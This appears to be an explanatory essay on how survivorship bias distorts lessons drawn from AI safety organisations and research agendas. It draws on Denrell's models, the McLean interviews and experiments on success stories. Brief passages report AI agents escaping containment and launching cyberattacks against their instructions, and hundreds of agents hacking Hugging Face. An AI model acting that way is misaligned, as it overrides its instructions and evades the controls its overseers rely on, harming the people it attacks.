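# What the AI safety field wrongly learns from surviving labs and research agendas

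## The AI safety field and the lessons it draws from its own history

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In its widest sense, the term covers a good deal of ordinary engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, the largest group of which dealt with noisy data and outliers. "The AI safety field" usually has a narrower meaning, the researchers, organizations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, up to and including human extinction. They worry that companies will build AI systems more capable than people and then fail to control them. Roughly 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022.

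In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the UN Security Council that AI agents had already escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks that went against their instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said the companies that build such systems admit to catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions".

Safety groups take several forms. Some are university institutes, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Others are nonprofits funded mostly by donations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research, and METR, which evaluates the most capable models. Advocacy groups such as PauseAI campaign in public. A growing share of safety research is done by teams at frontier companies, which train the most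 capable models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known). *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long article published in late 2025 by the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field's drift away from universities and towards companies and nonprofits.

### From 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the field's oldest organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its original stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; its mission later became reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. It took the name MIRI in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. In these years the field was small, close to transhumanism, and dependent on a few donors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

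Funding grew in the mid-2010s. OpenAI started in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI the next year. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default, and in 2020 it gave up much of that private research. Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021.

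In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a new source of grants for the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI turned from research towards policy and communication, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had set up a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

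In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer models away from commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) put its first donations at $30 million. Late that year Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computations inside a neural network. By September 2026 Anthropic, which now makes some of the most capable models, had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important employees who had not left agreed in public that the companies' race could end in disaster (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning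 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In October Bengio urged such employees to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

### Survivors, and what an observer misses

People entering the field can't rerun these twenty-six years, so a student choosing a first project or a donor choosing whom to fund looks at what happened to others. Organizational researchers call this vicarious learning, which *Coactive Vicarious Learning* (Myers, 2018) defines as learning "through being exposed to and making meaning from another's experience".

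The AI safety field can draw lessons mainly from its organizations and its research agendas. A research agenda, such as mechanistic interpretability, is a sustained programme of work built on one idea about how to make AI safe, and several organizations can share it. A survivor is an organization or agenda that is still active and visible when someone looks for lessons, whether or not it has reduced risk.

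Jerker Denrell, a scholar of organizational behavior, described the problem with learning from survivors in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). The organizations that observers can see at any moment are those left after a selective process has removed a large fraction of the original population, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Failure is therefore undersampled, meaning that failures make up a smaller share of the observed sample than of all attempts. If twenty groups try an idea and fifteen fail, an observer who finds the five survivors and only two of the failures will see a failure rate of two in seven, when the true rate is three in four.

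Krakovsky (2004), in a plain-language account of Denrell's work, explains that companies with unsuccessful strategies either go out of business or change their approach, and in both cases information about the strategy becomes scarce. AI safety has examples of both. The Future of Humanity Institute closed, while MIRI changed its approach but kept its name and website. A newcomer who lists today's organizations will therefore count MIRI as a survivor and may never learn which agendas it abandoned.

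### What "it worked" can mean

People who call an approach to AI safety successful may mean that the organization is still open, that researchers still pursue the agenda, or that the risk of severe harm went down. One of these can easily be true without the others. MIRI is still open, for example, but a research programme that was once central to its plans has ended. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method spread through the industry. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that it helped make ChatGPT usable and so helped bring billions of dollars into the race that the field feared. If the essay is right, the agenda thrived while the risk of severe harm increased. Paul Christiano, one of the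 method's main developers, thinks it mattered little to ChatGPT's effect.

Nobody has observed a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe has not happened and might happen only once, so there are no rates to compare before and after an intervention. If it never happens, it will still be hard to tell whether safety work prevented it or the danger was smaller than people thought.

In place of observation, the field relies on expert judgement, and the experts' views are diverging. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to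 hold AI companies accountable*, takes nearly the opposite view. He reports that his former manager Evan Hubinger sincerely believes the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10%.

Smaller harms are easier to see. Benton mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He warns against scoring companies by such incidents, because he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had none as severe. Tests also yield real measurements, but only of current models. So no safety group, active or defunct, has a proven record of reducing the risk that the field exists to reduce. When people speak of a group's track record, they nearly always mean that it survived, had influence, or set an agenda that others took up.

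### What seventeen insiders thought had gone wrong

The fullest record of how the field judged its own past around 2024 is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews that the nonprofit FAR.AI published in May of that year. McLean conducted semi-structured interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe, what might prevent one, and whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. He chose people for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority, and for how easily he could reach them.

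| Mistake | Respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| Overreliance on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Insularity towards other groups and disciplines | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which safety concerns helped to found | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Coziness with those companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development | 3 |
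| Neglect of policy and the public | 3 |

The numbers are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview. If nine people raised a complaint, the other eight did not necessarily reject it. There was no consensus, and some respondents flatly disagreed with others (one favored a pause). Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gave the bleakest verdict, saying of the community's track record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

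McLean acknowledges that everyone he asked already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI poses an existential risk. He also notes that none of the 17 respondents was from MIRI. He approached some of its staff, but none was available. He calls this especially problematic because many respondents criticized MIRI and he had little chance to include its side. MIRI was still operating at the time, but its absence affects a reader trying to learn from the interviews much as a defunct organization's would, because many respondents explain why MIRI's approach was a mistake and almost none explain its purpose. The exception is Hubinger, who defended the early theoretical work by saying that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

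### Five lessons

Hubinger went on to tell McLean that now "the best work to do is all empirical". Probably the most widely shared lesson in the field is that experiments on current models are more valuable than theory, but this can mean two different things. Hubinger's claim is that experiments became more valuable once the models became smarter, so theory could have been the right choice in 2015. Garriga-Alonso told McLean that the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well and that the present ones will go the same way. Only this second claim is inferred from a record of failures, so it is the only one weakened if that record is incomplete.

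Support for experiments has not faded since. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is missing just one clever idea, and expects progress to take "multiple iterations of empirical experiments". Dissenters argue that empirical work is popular for reasons unrelated to its merit. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a self-described postmortem of the field, argues that the strategy that spreads is to work on easy problems instead of the ones on which humanity's survival plausibly depends. If so, the popularity of empirical work within the field is weak evidence that it is the right work.

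Many researchers also believe that safety work is best done inside frontier companies. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, described to Transformer the feeling that to work on state-of-the-art models, "you have to work in industry". Transformer points out that access varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more of it than academics. A second argument is that a more powerful employer might itself be a good thing, if it behaves responsibly and leads the rest of the industry to do the same. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* includes this among its reasons in favor, but notes that it cannot be true of every company at once. As a counterpoint, it cites outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Even Bengio, in the letter that asks employees to leave, grants that insiders have far more information and resources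 than the public. Benton had both at Anthropic but left for METR because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

A closely related view is that universities are poor places to do this work, partly because of cost and partly because of speed. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. The cost argument is strong for research that has to train a frontier model but much weaker for research that only has to study one. Some of McLean's respondents wanted more contact with universities, where peer review is stricter and the pool of talent larger.

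The belief that advocacy gives a poor return is the oddest of the five, because the best evidence that people held it comes from people who regret it. Three of McLean's respondents thought the movement had underestimated public opinion and policy. For a long time, he writes, most people in AI safety considered governance a dead end. They hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and have whoever built the first human-level AI adopt the solution. One respondent attributed this to mistrust of governments, another to people wanting the answer to be the kind of work they enjoyed. Neither explanation involves anyone having tried advocacy and measured the result. Opinion has since changed considerably. In February 2026, 58 attendees of an invitation-only meeting of the field's leaders each chose up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were in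 the top group, and technical safety research came tenth of fourteen. The guest list leaned towards one cluster of opinion, so the result reflects the views of some influential people, not the whole field. The older belief survives mostly in narrower forms, such as the view that calls for a pause backfire.

The last lesson is that a company's own governance cannot restrain it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and they lost their seats when he returned within days. Time (2024) quotes their conclusion from the following May that without external oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events. Unlike the other lessons, this one is drawn from a public failure.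 It is also hard to reconcile with the case for working inside the companies, because anyone who accepts both has to explain how a safety team could steer a company when its own board could not.

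## How leaving out failures makes risky practices look better

Leaving out failures makes almost any approach look better than it is. An observer could still tell which approach was best if all of them benefited equally, but Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that risky practices benefit more than others. They can seem to bring success even when they are unrelated to performance across all organizations, including those that failed.

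His argument starts from a practice that widens the spread of results without raising their average. Organizations that adopt it have more very good outcomes than their cautious rivals, and more very bad ones. Those with very bad outcomes close or drop the practice, and observers lose sight of them. Observers still see the ones with very good outcomes and nearly all the cautious organizations, which rarely do badly enough to close. Anyone who then compares the organizations that remain finds that the risk-takers did better. That is true of the survivors, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a new organization would do better by taking the same risks.

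According to Krakovsky, Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. This misleads nobody, because unsuccessful executives brush their teeth too. The mistake is harder to spot with risk-taking, because comparing people who took the risk with people who didn't seems to confirm that it works. Denrell had the idea during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence after early failures and their ability to win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these traits were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly", since a founder who gives up at the first setback or can't persuade anyone to invest has little to lose.

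### Two hundred imaginary groups

Suppose that 100 cautious safety groups and 100 bold ones start at the same time. Every cautious group scores 50. Half of the bold groups score 90 and the other half score 10. Groups that score below 30 shut down. The last column of the table changes only the share of bold groups that score 90, from half to 30%.

| | Cautious | Bold, half succeed | Bold, 30% succeed |
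|---|---|---|---|
| Groups at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average score of all groups | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Groups that close | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Average score of survivors | 50 | 90 | 90 |

When half of the bold groups succeed, boldness makes no difference to the average score, so its correlation with the score across all 200 groups is zero. Among the 150 survivors the correlation is perfect, because every bold group has 90 and every cautious one has 50. When only 30% of the bold groups succeed, boldness lowers the average score and the correlation across all 200 groups falls to about −0.3, but it is still perfect among the survivors.

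More generally, if a fraction *p* of the bold groups succeed, their true average is 10 + 80*p*, while the survivors' average is 90 whatever *p* is. With *p* at 1%, the true average would be 10.8, and the one surviving bold group would still score 90. A founder deciding whether to be bold needs to know *p* but can't learn it from the survivors' scores. The founder could estimate it from the number of survivors, but only if they also knew how many groups started (a later section covers ways to correct for this).

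In practice people hear about some failures, but this helps less than one might expect. In the case where 30% of bold groups succeed, if one in ten of the failed ones stays visible, the visible bold groups still average about 75. An observer would have to find 30 of the 70 failures before bold groups looked no better than cautious ones, and all 50 failures in the case where half succeed.

The successes of surviving groups are a bad argument for risky practices when failures are left out, but that doesn't make the practices a mistake. If 60% of the bold groups succeeded, their true average would be 58 and a founder would be right to copy them, even though the survivors would look the same as they do in the table. Denrell conceded to Krakovsky that his idea is not enough to identify what causes success, because the data are noisy and chance plays a part.

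For safety groups, the score represents whatever attracts money and people. It doesn't measure reductions in risk or harm to outsiders. When an ordinary company's gamble fails, its investors bear most of the loss. If a safety group's gamble failed by speeding up dangerous AI, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. The true average for bold groups could therefore be lower than even a full list of closures would suggest.

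### Unreliable, uninformed and concentrated practices

Denrell's 2003 paper identifies three kinds of practice that look better than they are when only survivors are sampled: unreliable practices, uninformed practices, and practices that concentrate resources in one place. An unreliable practice gives very different results from one use to the next, so the bold groups above are an example.

A group that concentrates its budget on one project gets more extreme results because it has no other projects to average out a success or failure. Suppose each project is equally likely to score 90 or 10, a group's score is the average of its projects, and groups that score below 30 close. A group that divides its budget among ten independent projects closes only about 5% of the time, and the survivors average about 51. A group that funds only one project closes half the time and scores 90 if it survives.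 Both kinds of group have a true average of 50, but among survivors, those that funded one project score nearly forty points higher.

Business writers often advise companies to focus on a single core business, and many successful companies have done so. According to Krakovsky, Denrell responded by pointing to Kodak and Xerox, since some companies that focus on one product do very poorly over time. In *Selection bias and the perils of benchmarking* (2005), Denrell extended the warning to following best practices and building a strong culture, which may contribute to failure as much as to success. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a company with a single core business is a group that puts all its researchers on one agenda. If the agenda does well, the group becomes known for its focus.

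Leaving out failures also makes ignorance look good, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose that a group must choose between two research directions, one of which will score 90 and the other 10. A group that guesses is right half the time. A group that investigates first is right 70% of the time, but investigating lowers its score by five points either way. Investigators then average 61 and guessers 50, so investigating is worthwhile. But if the groups that chose the wrong direction have closed, the surviving guessers have 90 and the surviving investigators 85. Comparing only survivors shows the five points lost to investigating but not the failures it prevented.

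Risky practices can look good even when no failures are left out, if people pay most attention to winners. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is likely to be the firm with the widest spread of possible results, whatever its average. For example, suppose the scores of 100 cautious groups follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the scores of 100 bold groups follow one with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20. The best cautious group will typically score about 63 and the best bold group about 95, even though bold groups do worse on average. A weak competitor in such a contest has good reason to gamble, because it is unlikely to win otherwise.

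A risky practice can also look safe until it fails. In *Good Night, and Good Luck*, Liu and De Rond (2016) attribute the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to the habit of counting lucky near-misses as successes. Their review of management research suggests that scholars of success seldom think about luck. The word "luck" appeared in only about 2% of the articles in six leading journals, though some researchers discussed much the same thing under other names.

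### When surviving longer stops being a sign of skill

The argument so far depends on some practices being riskier than others. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) drops that assumption and finds that survivors can still be misleading. In its model, an observer wants to copy the most capable firms in an industry and has to decide when to look. It can be a mistake to wait until competition has removed the weak firms, even though that seems the obvious choice.

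The model has 50 firms. Each has a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck. A firm draws its luck once, when it enters, and keeps it for life, which represents an early break with lasting effects. All firms draw their luck from the same distribution, so skilled firms take the same risk as unskilled ones. In every period the lowest 10% of performers leave, and new firms replace them, each with an even chance of being skilled.

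Denrell and colleagues simulated the model 10,000 times for each kind of luck. When luck followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of skilled firms rose over time. They then tried a *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is also symmetrical but has far longer tails, so enormous strokes of luck occasionally occur. The share of skilled firms rose at first, then fell back close to its starting point of 50%. Firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20.

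If a firm's luck never changes, its performance is the same in every period. Surviving 100 periods therefore shows only that the firm's single draw at entry was high enough to clear the latest bar. The bar rises each period because each round removes the worst remaining firms. After many rounds, only firms with extreme performance are left, so what matters is how many of the firms above a very high bar are skilled.

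Call the bar *c* and the luck ε. An unskilled firm clears the bar if its luck exceeds *c*. A skilled firm has one point in hand and needs only *c* − 1. Since the two types start out equally common, Bayes' rule gives the share of skilled firms among those above the bar:

P(ε > *c* − 1) / [P(ε > *c* − 1) + P(ε > *c*)]

The two distributions give very different values for this share.

| Bar (*c*) | Skilled share, normal luck | Skilled share, long-tailed luck |
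|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

If luck is normally distributed, extreme values become rare so quickly that one point of skill matters more as the bar rises. At a bar of 5, a firm with that extra point is about 110 times as likely to clear the bar as an unskilled firm. With long-tailed luck the advantage shrinks, and at a bar of 10 the skilled firm is only 1.1 times as likely to clear it. A firm lucky enough to get near 10 probably has luck well beyond 10, so the extra point hardly ever determines whether it clears the bar.

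Formally, a distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed amount *y*, the ratio P(ε > *c* + *y*) / P(ε > *c*) approaches 1 as *c* grows. Denrell and colleagues proved that when luck is fixed at entry, the skilled share among survivors returns to 50%, the same as among new entrants, if and only if the distribution is long-tailed. In that case, the longest survivors are as likely to be skilled as newcomers picked at random, so their age is no longer a reason to learn from them.

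The same result follows from tracking the firms that leave in each round, which are those just above the previous bar. The hazard function, *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)), where *f* is the density of luck and *F* its cumulative distribution, describes how likely a value that has passed *x* is to lie immediately above it. At a bar of *c*, unskilled firms leave at a rate set by *h*(*c*) and skilled firms at a rate set by *h*(*c* − 1). For the normal distribution, *h* always increases, so unskilled firms always leave faster. For long-tailed luck, *h* eventually decreases, and from then on skilled firms leave faster. By then, the unskilled firms with ordinary luck have left, and those that remain had extreme luck and are far above the bar. Many skilled firms survived the early rounds on skill and moderate luck, and the rising bar is now reaching them.

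The decline disappears if firms draw new luck in every period. Denrell and colleagues proved that the skilled share of a group of firms that started together then rises in every round, for any continuous distribution of luck, long-tailed or not. A firm that lasts 20 periods has passed 20 separate tests. If half the firms are skilled at the start, and skilled firms pass each test with a probability of 95% and unskilled firms with a probability of 85%, skilled firms make up 75% of the survivors after 10 rounds and 90% after 20. Passing a later test with a very high bar may be weak evidence of skill, but the survivors have also passed the earlier, more informative tests.

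Denrell and colleagues call their model a toy and tested how much its details matter. The skilled share still declined when newcomers could copy a survivor's skill nine times in ten. In one set of simulations, it declined when 90% of a firm's performance carried over to the next period but levelled off at 80%. It also levelled off when survival depended only weakly on performance.

Their variation on imitation, in which no agent shuts down, comes closest to how researchers choose agendas. Each agent looks at a randomly chosen agent and copies its strategy if it is doing better. With long-tailed luck, the better strategy spreads at first and then becomes less common. Agents who try the worse strategy and have ordinary luck soon abandon it, so the few who keep it are the extremely lucky ones, and others begin to copy them. A field could therefore drift towards a worse agenda even if no group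 closed and every group remained visible.

*A normative theory of luck* provides some evidence of this outside simulations, from 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit reached, on average, between 40th and 45th place with their next single. Acts whose last single had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted next single, so a record company that wanted talent would have done better to sign them than the stars. But extreme success is not always the least reliable kind. In the paper's survey of academics, papers with moderately high citation counts sometimes got fewer votes for impact than papers cited less.

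### When survival is evidence of skill

In the model, the share of survivors who are skilled declines only if luck has a long tail, skill matters little by comparison, performance depends strongly on earlier performance, and the bar for survival rises as weaker competitors leave. If any of these conditions is missing, survival is better evidence of skill.

Denrell and colleagues contrast share trading with the 100-metre dash. A trader with no special ability can have a wonderful year by luck, but a person who normally takes 15 seconds to run 100 metres will never finish in under 10 that way, so anyone who does is certainly fast. Business falls between the two. A poor manufacturer won't make excellent products by accident, but it may become very profitable if one of its products happens to become fashionable.

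The simulations with new draws show that how long luck lasts matters as well as how large it can be. A laboratory that keeps producing results in unrelated projects, with different staff and funders, has passed several tests that are at least partly independent, while one that has survived for ten years on the reputation of one early paper has passed something closer to a single test.

The bar for survival rises because firms compete. If every firm above a fixed standard survives, the share of survivors who are skilled never declines, however long the distribution's tails. A funder creates this situation by supporting every group that meets a set standard, but not by spending a fixed budget on the strongest applicants each year.

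All of this assumes that survival depends on performance. Denrell and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-connected and powerful firms lasted a long time despite being inefficient, and in which size protected firms from competition. They also cite work on practices that start badly and improve with experience, so a firm may fail before it benefits from them. A firm's survival is good evidence only of the qualities that kept it alive. In AI safety, those may include skill at raising money. A new group might reasonably want to learn that skill from a survivor, but it is little evidence of the merits of the survivor's research.

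### Early luck in AI safety

Whether safety groups resemble traders or sprinters probably depends a good deal on their early years. What follows is an inference from the models and the field's history, not a measurement of how much any group was affected by its founding date or first large donor.

Luck in this field seems to last. A first large grant pays for researchers, whose papers and contacts help win the next one. Lucky timing also lasts, since a group's founding date never changes. MIRI started when it had almost no rivals, which nobody can repeat today. Bad luck can be just as unrelated to merit, as it was for any group counting on the FTX Future Fund when FTX collapsed.

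Early money can also protect a group for years afterwards. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model in which firms' resources go up and down at random and a firm fails when they run out. Older firms are less likely to fail because they were lucky early on and built up reserves, even though no firm in the model learns or is more capable than another. A safety group with a generous first donor could look well run for the same reason.

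It is harder to say whether the luck is long-tailed, though results in similar kinds of work can be. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. If grants and influence in AI safety are anywhere near as uneven, a few early breaks could outweigh ordinary differences in skill. But uneven results may also come from uneven ability. In simulations by Denrell and colleagues, average skill kept rising when skill and luck were both long-tailed, so someone who believes a few researchers are hundreds of times better than their peers has reason to trust survivors more.

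The bar for survival may not have risen much either. The field has been growing fast, and while money is plentiful even a mediocre group can stay open. Most groups have also had only a few rounds of funding. In a version of the long-tailed model with no newcomers, the skilled share peaks after about nine rounds, when more than 60% of the original firms have gone. A young field probably hasn't reached that peak yet, and at this stage surviving groups are somewhat better on average than new ones. But even at the peak, a surviving firm has only a two-thirds chance of being skilled, up from one half at the start.

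On balance, the survival of AI safety organizations seems to depend more on the luck they started with than on new luck along the way. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and would remain weak even if they lasted another twenty years on the same advantages. The survival of a research agenda can be stronger evidence if people who don't share a donor or a reputation take it up and get their own results, because each attempt is then roughly a new draw of luck. An agenda that spreads because a famous group pursues it doesn't provide this stronger evidence.

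The 2017 model also suggests that better evidence can be found in activities that an organization's early luck doesn't help. Denrell and colleagues mention a study in which firms filed more patents as they aged, but other firms eventually cited the new patents less. They suggest that the number of patents reflected past good fortune and the citations reflected current ability, though they note the usual explanation is that older firms' knowledge becomes less relevant to others. The equivalent for a safety group would be a new line of work that it started without its old reputation. Such cases are hard to find. When MIRI turned to policy and communication in 2024, for example, it still had the name recognition it had built over two decades.

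## Why readers trust success stories after being told they are selective

Experiments suggest that people can know a set of examples is biased and still let it change their minds. Even educated readers who are familiar with survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as representative of everything that was tried, may therefore not discount success stories enough to make up for the missing failures.

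### The same five companies with different founders

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested this by asking whether a start-up is more likely to become a "unicorn", which investors value at over $1 billion, if its founder graduated from college or dropped out. They registered their design and analysis plan in advance and recruited 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They randomly assigned each person to see five unicorns whose founders had graduated, five whose founders had dropped out, or, in the control group, no examples.

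Both lists contained the same five companies. This was possible because many unicorns have one founder of each kind. At Spotify, for instance, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek dropped out. Participants also read that not everyone agreed with the claim and that plenty of unicorns had the opposite kind of founder. They then answered questions that checked whether they understood the bias in the examples. Lifchits and colleagues excluded anyone who got these wrong or didn't acknowledge how the bonus worked, which left 1,317 people. In their supplementary materials, they report similar results with everyone included.

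Each participant then bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate or a dropout, and stood to win $1 if that founder had started a unicorn. Participants read in the instructions that both founders would come from a representative database that left out the examples. People who had seen graduates bet on the graduate 87% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had seen dropouts and 47% for the control group. If people had fully discounted the examples, both groups would have been near 47% instead of 55 percentage points apart.

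Of the participants who saw graduates, 85% rated themselves at least "fairly confident", as did 78% of those who saw dropouts, though that label started only a third of the way along the scale. The examples can't have produced much of this confidence, because 74% of the control group reported it too.

Lifchits and colleagues offered no reason why either kind of founder should do better, but many participants supplied one. Among those who saw graduates, 49% gave a causal explanation for their bet, and 85% of these favored the graduate. Among those who saw dropouts, 32% gave one, and 59% of these favored the dropout. One participant thought a business degree would give a founder more insight, while another imagined the dropout as a creative visionary. The control group gave explanations most often (66%) and split almost evenly between the two sides. People can evidently think of a cause for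 either answer without any data. So a convincing account of why a surviving AI safety group did well adds little to the fact that it survived.

The experiment has weaknesses. The bets used real money, but each was worth only a fifth of a cent on average because Lifchits and colleagues gave every founder a 1-in-500 chance of success. They acknowledge that forcing people to choose between two options may have inflated the effect, since a small influence can decide the choice of someone with no strong view. They also warned everyone who saw examples, so the results show that the warning wasn't enough but not how much it helped. However, popular books add vivid stories and arguments to their examples, and Lifchits and colleagues expect those to sway readers more than a bare list did.

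### Choosing the cases and choosing the feature

A success story can mislead through the writer's choice of cases or choice of features. Denrell's work is about the choice of cases, specifically the habit of studying successes and ignoring failures. Lifchits and colleagues think people are less likely to notice the choice of features. Every organization has many features, and a writer who wants a clear story stresses one or two. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with an imaginary population in which four out of five hand-picked successes share a feature. Only six of all 17 successes have that feature, and it is more common among the failures.

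A writer can credit success to an irrelevant feature without any intent to deceive. Suppose that half of all safety groups have a founder with a doctorate and that this makes no difference to their success. In a random sample of five successful groups, at least four will have such a founder about 19% of the time. If the writer checks ten features like this, all independent of one another, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will be shared by four or more of the five groups.

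Surviving AI safety groups can support opposite lessons, much as the five companies did. Someone who favors working inside frontier companies can point to the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and someone who favors independence can point to METR and Apollo Research. These examples are all real, but they leave out the teams and nonprofits that no longer exist.

### When successes alone are enough

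It is sometimes possible to learn from successes without studying any failures. Lifchits and colleagues derive the condition from Bayes' rule, which gives

P(success | feature) = P(feature | success) × P(success) / P(feature)

and a matching equation for organizations without the feature. The overall success rate, P(success), appears in both equations and cancels when one compares them. What remains is a simple test. Organizations with the feature are more likely to succeed than those without it if, and only if,

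P(feature | success) > P(feature).

If 40% of successful founders dropped out of college but only 30% of all founders did, dropouts are more likely than other founders to succeed. If 50% of all founders dropped out, dropouts are less likely to succeed.

To use the test, a reader needs a representative sample of successes for the left side and the feature's rate in the whole population for the right. Success stories seldom provide such a sample, because writers choose a few cases that fit. The population rate can also be hard to find. Lifchits and colleagues describe a quick online search for the college dropout rate that turned up 57% for students who hadn't finished after six years, 33% for those who had left entirely, and 2% for Harvard. None of these is the rate among people who start companies.

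If 30% of the bold groups succeed in the previous section's example of two hundred imaginary groups, 30 bold and 100 cautious groups survive. Bold groups make up 50% of those that started but 23% of the survivors, so the test shows that boldness lowers the chance of survival, even though the bold survivors have the higher scores. If success means a score of 90 instead, every successful group is bold, and the test correctly shows that boldness makes a 90 more likely, but it doesn't measure how badly the other 70 bold groups did. A reader therefore has to decide what counts as success before using the test.

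The failures still matter to the test because they are part of the population on the right-hand side. A reader needs to know that each failed group existed and whether it had the feature, but not why it failed.

### When people know exactly how the cases were chosen

Perhaps a disclaimer is too vague, and people would do better with precise information about the selection. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, gave participants a full description of how their data arose. In their investment game, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and each investor saw only one of the dice. Participants could also look at past projects. In the main version, these included failed investments but no projects that earlier investors had turned down.

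One example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose earlier investors saw the second die and invested only if it showed 8 or more. A newcomer sees an 8 on the first die and finds that 60% of the past projects on record with the same first roll succeeded. The newcomer's own project has a 28% chance, because nobody has screened it on the second die.

Participants relied heavily on earlier investors' record and invested too often. This bias disappeared when newcomers could recognize what had attracted the earlier investors. It grew among naive participants when Barron and colleagues replaced one in three human players with a computer that did not make this mistake. A careful investor turns down more weak projects, which leaves a more flattering record for others. Similarly, if experienced AI safety researchers are good at choosing which projects to start, their completed projects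 may make an agenda look easier than it is for a newcomer with an ordinary idea.

In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with their choices in lotteries with known odds. The overwhelming majority were at least partly naive about selection. A simpler process made people less naive, but substantial error remained. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes a different pattern in another experiment, where most people either completely ignored selection or fully corrected for it. It also argues that clear reminders should make the error rarer. If people do divide this way, a large average effect like the one Lifchits and colleagues found could hide a minority who reason well.

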